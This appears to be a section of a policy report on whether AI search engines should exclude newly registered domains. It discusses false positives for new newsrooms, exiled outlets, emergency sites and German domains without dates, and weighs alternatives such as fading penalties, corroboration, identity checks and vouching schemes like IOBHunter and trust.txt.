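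It can take months for anyone to notice that a site was wrongly blocked. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Indicator of Benignity*, studied complaints made between 2019 and 2024 to Palo Alto Networks, whose firewalls protect more than 65,000 organizations. Customers reported 123,491 cases of wrongly blocked domains, across all of the company's detectors, and the company agreed with 121,073 of them (98%). That rate doesn't measure how often the detectors were wrong, because many of the sites belonged to small businesses that had removed a hacker's code before the complaint arrived.

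Only about 23% of the complaints arrived within 30 days of detection, and half took more than 120 days. If the same delays applied to a 30-day age rule, most wrongly blocked sites would be unblocked before anyone complained. The number of complaints would then greatly understate the rule's harm to legitimate sites.

Customers of filtering services notice some errors. In *New Domain Needs Configurable Number of Days*, Isaac told DNSFilter that the new-domain filter's 30-day window was "way too long" and that false positives had forced him to turn the filter off. He asked for two or three days, and the company later added a filter for domains registered in the past 24 hours. The 24-hour filter leaves nearly all legitimate sites unblocked, but only 7.4% of the attacker-created domains in the 2026 data were that young when detected.

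A filter can also get a domain's age wrong. In *Block Newly Registered Domains*, a user of the filtering service NextDNS reports that it suddenly blocked several long-established sites as new, even though WHOIS listed old registration dates. Another user could not reproduce the problem.

Exempting popular sites, the usual remedy for false positives, does little for new sites. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that all the major popularity lists combined covered at most 38% of the domains in the complaints. In spring 2025 they found another 4,338 wrongly blocked domains, of which only six were on Tranco's list of the top million sites.

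### New newsrooms

Few local newsrooms open in the United States, but some communities have no other. According to What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025), more than 300 local news outlets opened in five years, and 80% of them were online only. That is roughly 60 a year, so a 30-day rule would flag about five of them at any time and a 180-day rule about 30. These numbers are too small for an AI company to notice in its overall error rate.

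Excluding new sites would matter most in places without another news source. Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) counts 238 US counties with no local source of news, 26 more than a year earlier. Closures in 2026 left five counties along a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois with essentially no local journalism. If a laid-off reporter there had registered a domain on 1 September 2026 and started covering the county elections, the site would have been 63 days old on election day. A 90-day minimum age would have excluded what may have been the only independent account of the candidates.

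Axios (2025) found that news startups mainly serve large cities and coastal regions, and that nearly half of the new digital outlets are nonprofits that depend on donations. The Courier-Herald reports that 98% of the money from the 10,000 largest journalism grants of the past five years went to urban organizations. Rural newsrooms are therefore the most likely to be their county's only news source and among the least able to pay for help with their standing in AI search.

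### Outlets that have to move

An age filter counts an established publication as new when it moves to another domain, as Gambling Insider's former publisher apparently did after selling the title. Outlets in exile often have to move. Novaya Gazeta, one of Russia's best-known independent newspapers, stopped publishing in March 2022 under pressure from the authorities. Journalists who had left the country started Novaya Gazeta Europe in April, and Russia blocked its website before the month ended. If they registered the domain shortly before the launch, a 30-day rule would have flagged the site for as long as readers in Russia could open it normally.

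Some blocked outlets publish copies of their sites at new addresses and replace each address when censors find it. Phishers also keep registering new domains because their old ones end up on blocklists. A detector trained on phishing could easily mistake an outlet's copies for phishing sites, because the copies are young, numerous and short-lived, and they imitate a known brand.

### Emergency sites and new companies

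Governments and companies also set up sites in a hurry. The US government launched COVIDtests.gov in January 2022 so that households could order free tests, and for its first weeks the site was the best source on how to get one. An exemption for .gov would have solved that case, since only government bodies can register there, but private organizations have no equivalent domain ending.

In September 2017, after thieves stole the personal data of more than 140 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, the company put its help site on a new domain, equifaxsecurity2017.com. A software developer, Nick Sweeting, set up a copy at securityequifax2017.com to show how easily a criminal could do the same. Equifax's Twitter account then sent several customers to the copy. Both domains were new, so an age rule would have removed the real site along with the copy. A check for links from equifax.com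 would have distinguished them.

A new company's own website is usually the best source for its prices, opening hours and products. If an AI search engine excludes the site, it has to rely on what others have written about the company, as in the Ahrefs test with the invented paperweight maker. A new company can get around the filter by buying an old domain, but so can an attacker. As more legitimate companies do this, an old registration date becomes less useful for judging who runs a site.

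### When a registry publishes no date

Public records for the more than 17 million domains under .de, Germany's country-code ending, give the date of the last change but no creation date. If an AI search engine treated a missing date as suspicious, it would flag a German hospital that had been online for 25 years along with a scam shop set up last week. The false-positive rate among .de sites would be close to 100%, and people searching in German would lose far more sources than people searching in English.

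Developers can avoid this by choosing carefully how to score a missing date. The CRED-1 score by Loth and colleagues uses the site's category instead. In effect, a "mixed" site without a date scores as if it were ten years old, a "reliable" one as if it were 20, and a "fake" one as if it had been registered today. The missing date therefore adds no separate penalty. An AI search engine can't copy this method directly, because experts haven't categorized most of the sites it finds.

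The engine could look for other evidence of age. A certificate from 2018 or a web-archive copy from 2009 shows that somebody, perhaps a previous owner, was using the name by then. If a site has no dated trace, its age would remain unknown and the engine could rely on its other signals. An attacker could hide a new domain's age by choosing a domain ending whose registry doesn't publish registration dates, but without old certificates or archive copies the domain still wouldn't look old.

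### An advantage for incumbents

An age rule favors established publishers over new ones. Under a 90-day rule, an AI system could not cite a newsroom that uncovers a scandal in its second month, but it could cite an older outlet that rewrites the story the next day. AI answers would then credit the older outlet, and some readers and bloggers would link to it, which would also help it in later searches.

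AI search currently gives small sites a slightly better chance than ordinary search does. Zhang and colleagues found that all six AI products spread their citations somewhat more evenly across domains than Google and Bing did. Newcomers still have little room. Among citations to sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, Wikipedia accounted for 32% overall and 41% in Gemini.

Filtering by age can block useful reports of breaking news. The first report of a chemical spill may come from a website that a residents' group set up that morning. A system that waits 30 days before using the site has in practice excluded it, because few people will still be asking about the spill by then.

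### Penalties that fade and rules for risky questions

A fixed cutoff treats a site on its 29th day as dangerous and on its 31st as normal. An engine could let the penalty fade gradually. For instance, it could give a site a weight of

*w* = 1 − 0.8 × 2^(−*t*/30)

where *t* is the domain's age in days. A site would start at 0.2 and reach 0.6 after 30 days, 0.8 after 60 and 0.9 after 90. An honest site with a strong article could then outrank an older competitor within weeks. An attacker who registers a domain and waits three months gets the same 0.9, so the formula limits the harm to newcomers without making evasion any harder. The company would also have to choose the starting weight and the speed of the fade by testing, since no study offers values for AI search.

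Another option is to apply the age filter only to risky questions, such as those about shopping and banking, but malicious sites turn up for other questions too. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the queries that returned a malicious domain concerned entertainment, people and society, finance or sports. Three of those subjects made up 63% of all the queries, so the result does not show that they are especially dangerous, but a filter limited to shopping and banking would miss them.

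Some risky subjects are also the ones where new sites are most valuable. Elections and disease outbreaks attract false claims, but they also lead honest people to set up newsrooms and public-health sites. A strict age rule would block these useful sites along with the misleading ones, so a company would do better to combine age with other evidence.

### Corroboration and warnings

An engine could take a new site's address and opening hours from the site itself but require a second source before repeating its medical claims. This would keep the engine from repeating the kelp article on thyroidfacts.example as long as no other source supported it. But an attacker can buy a supporting post on an established platform for about a dollar, so the engine would also have to check that the sources are independent.

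Requiring corroboration can exclude first reports, which by definition have none. If a new site is the only one reporting a chemical spill, the system could include the claim and attribute it: "The only source for this is a website registered 12 days ago." The reader then gets the report along with a reason to be careful.

At the rates in the first row of the table, eight of every nine sites flagged with a warning would be legitimate, and people would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with their URL detector, which flagged about two-thirds of the legitimate links. A label that only states the domain's age would be true for honest and dishonest sites alike. It could still put readers off a new clinic, and no published test has measured how people react to such a label in an AI answer.

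A new site can also earn trust through what it publishes. Eldifrawi and colleagues recommend rating a site on more than eight recent articles, which would take nine days for a newsroom that publishes one article a day and about two months for one that publishes weekly. They also tested an older method that relies on what a language model already knows, and most of its errors in judging factual accuracy were on the 30 newest sites. A company that replaces an age rule with a model's general impression of a site may therefore still penalize newcomers.

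### Appeals and identity checks

Site owners can appeal a penalty only if they know about it. When a workplace firewall blocks a site, employees see a notice and can complain. When an AI search engine drops a site, the owner gets no notice, and users don't know that a source is missing. The company running the search engine would need to offer a page where owners can look up their domain's status, as search engines already do for some penalties.

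Reviewers then have to decide whom to believe. Of the complaints that Liu, Sun and colleagues studied, 38% gave no reason. Some customers argued that a site must be safe because it was empty or only redirected to Google, but attackers use both tricks to hide from scanners. In about 8,000 cases the customer claimed to own the domain, a claim that reviewers can now rarely confirm from public records.

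EURid, the registry for .eu domains, uses a program to predict which new registrations are malicious and holds those back until the buyer confirms their identity. In tests, more than 80% of the flagged registrations were malicious, according to a presentation by EURid (2023). Honest buyers who are flagged have to make "a little extra effort", which harms them much less than losing a month of visitors.

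topDNS's *Not in Our Domain* describes applicants who sent EURid doctored documents to pass its identity check, although most people behind suspicious registrations disappeared. EURid is adding checks through credit cards and Europe's electronic identity system, which are harder to fake than a scanned passport. These checks would not stop someone willing to publish false medical advice under their own name.

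### Vouching by trusted sites

Vouching can help a site from its first day if an organization that people already trust is willing to confirm who runs it. Liu, Sun and colleagues built a program called IOBHunter that looks for such confirmation automatically:

1. It searches the web for pages that mention the domain.
2. A language model checks whether any of those pages connect the domain to a legitimate organization or app. Pages that anyone can write, such as social media posts, don't count.
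3. If one of the pages is on a government site, the domain passes.
4. Otherwise the program searches for the sites that host those pages, to see whether a government site confirms them, and continues for up to three rounds.

In one example, the program cleared hillcrestfoods.com because the business directory ZoomInfo listed it and the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website mentioned ZoomInfo. This is reasonable evidence that a food company exists. But the commission had not checked ZoomInfo's listings, and neither ZoomInfo nor the commission had checked what hillcrestfoods.com publishes. An attacker who gets a shell company into a business directory could pass the same way.

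The published precision of 99% depends heavily on the test set, which contained 66,639 accepted complaints and only 669 rejected ones. IOBHunter found confirmation for 68% of the accepted domains and 54% of the rejected ones. With groups of equal size, its precision would have been about 56%. Most of the rejected domains that passed were legitimate sites that hackers had taken over, so the program had correctly identified the owner, but an AI search engine would still have been wrong to cite the hackers' content.

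New sites benefit least from these checks because few pages mention them yet. When the researchers ran the program on about 1.07 million suspicious names, the search returned usable results for only 1.5%. Almost two-thirds of the legitimate domains that the program failed to clear in the earlier test had supporting evidence on social media, where a new shop or newsroom is likely to get its first mentions. Each search took 35 seconds on average, so a company would have to run these checks in advance.

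Publishers can also set up confirmation themselves with trust.txt, a text file on their site that names the associations they belong to and any other sites they control. Each association publishes a matching list of members. If a state press association added the reporter in Illinois to its list on the day the site opened, a search engine could confirm the membership within hours. An exiled newspaper could also use trust.txt to connect its old domain to its new one, provided it still controls the old one.

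Outlets in the Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders started, disclose who owns them, how they correct errors and how they separate news from advertising, and an outside auditor can certify their answers. This process provides much more information about a publisher than a membership list does, but an audit takes time and money that a two-person newsroom may not have in its first months.

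Content credentials are signed records attached to a photo, video or other file under a technical standard called C2PA. Software can use them to check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. An outlet can keep signing with the same identity after moving to a new domain, which makes credentials useful for exiled media. Credentials don't show whether a caption is true, and a file without them may be genuine.

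| Scheme | What it verifies | When an honest new site can have it | How an attacker could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Who registered the domain | Before launch | Forged documents, a stolen card or a willing front person |
| Chain of trusted pages | That the domain belongs to a known organization | Once a trusted page mentions it | A listing in a business directory, or a lapsed domain that old pages still mention |
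| trust.txt | That two sites confirm their connection | First day, with a partner's help | A fake association, or one that admits anybody |
| Journalism Trust Initiative | Ownership disclosure and editorial procedures | After an audit | Procedures that exist only on paper, or the purchase of a certified outlet |
| Content credentials | Who signed a file and whether it has changed | First day | A certificate for a shell company, or a stolen signing key |

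None of these would immediately help an independent clinic that belongs to no association and that nobody has written about. The best evidence that such a clinic is real is probably its government licensing record, which exists before the first patient arrives. Licensing registers usually list a name and a street address but no website, so thyroidfacts.example could copy a real clinic's license number. If registers also listed each clinic's domain, an AI search engine could confirm the real clinic's site on the day it opened, and could see that the number on thyroidfacts.example belongs to a different domain.
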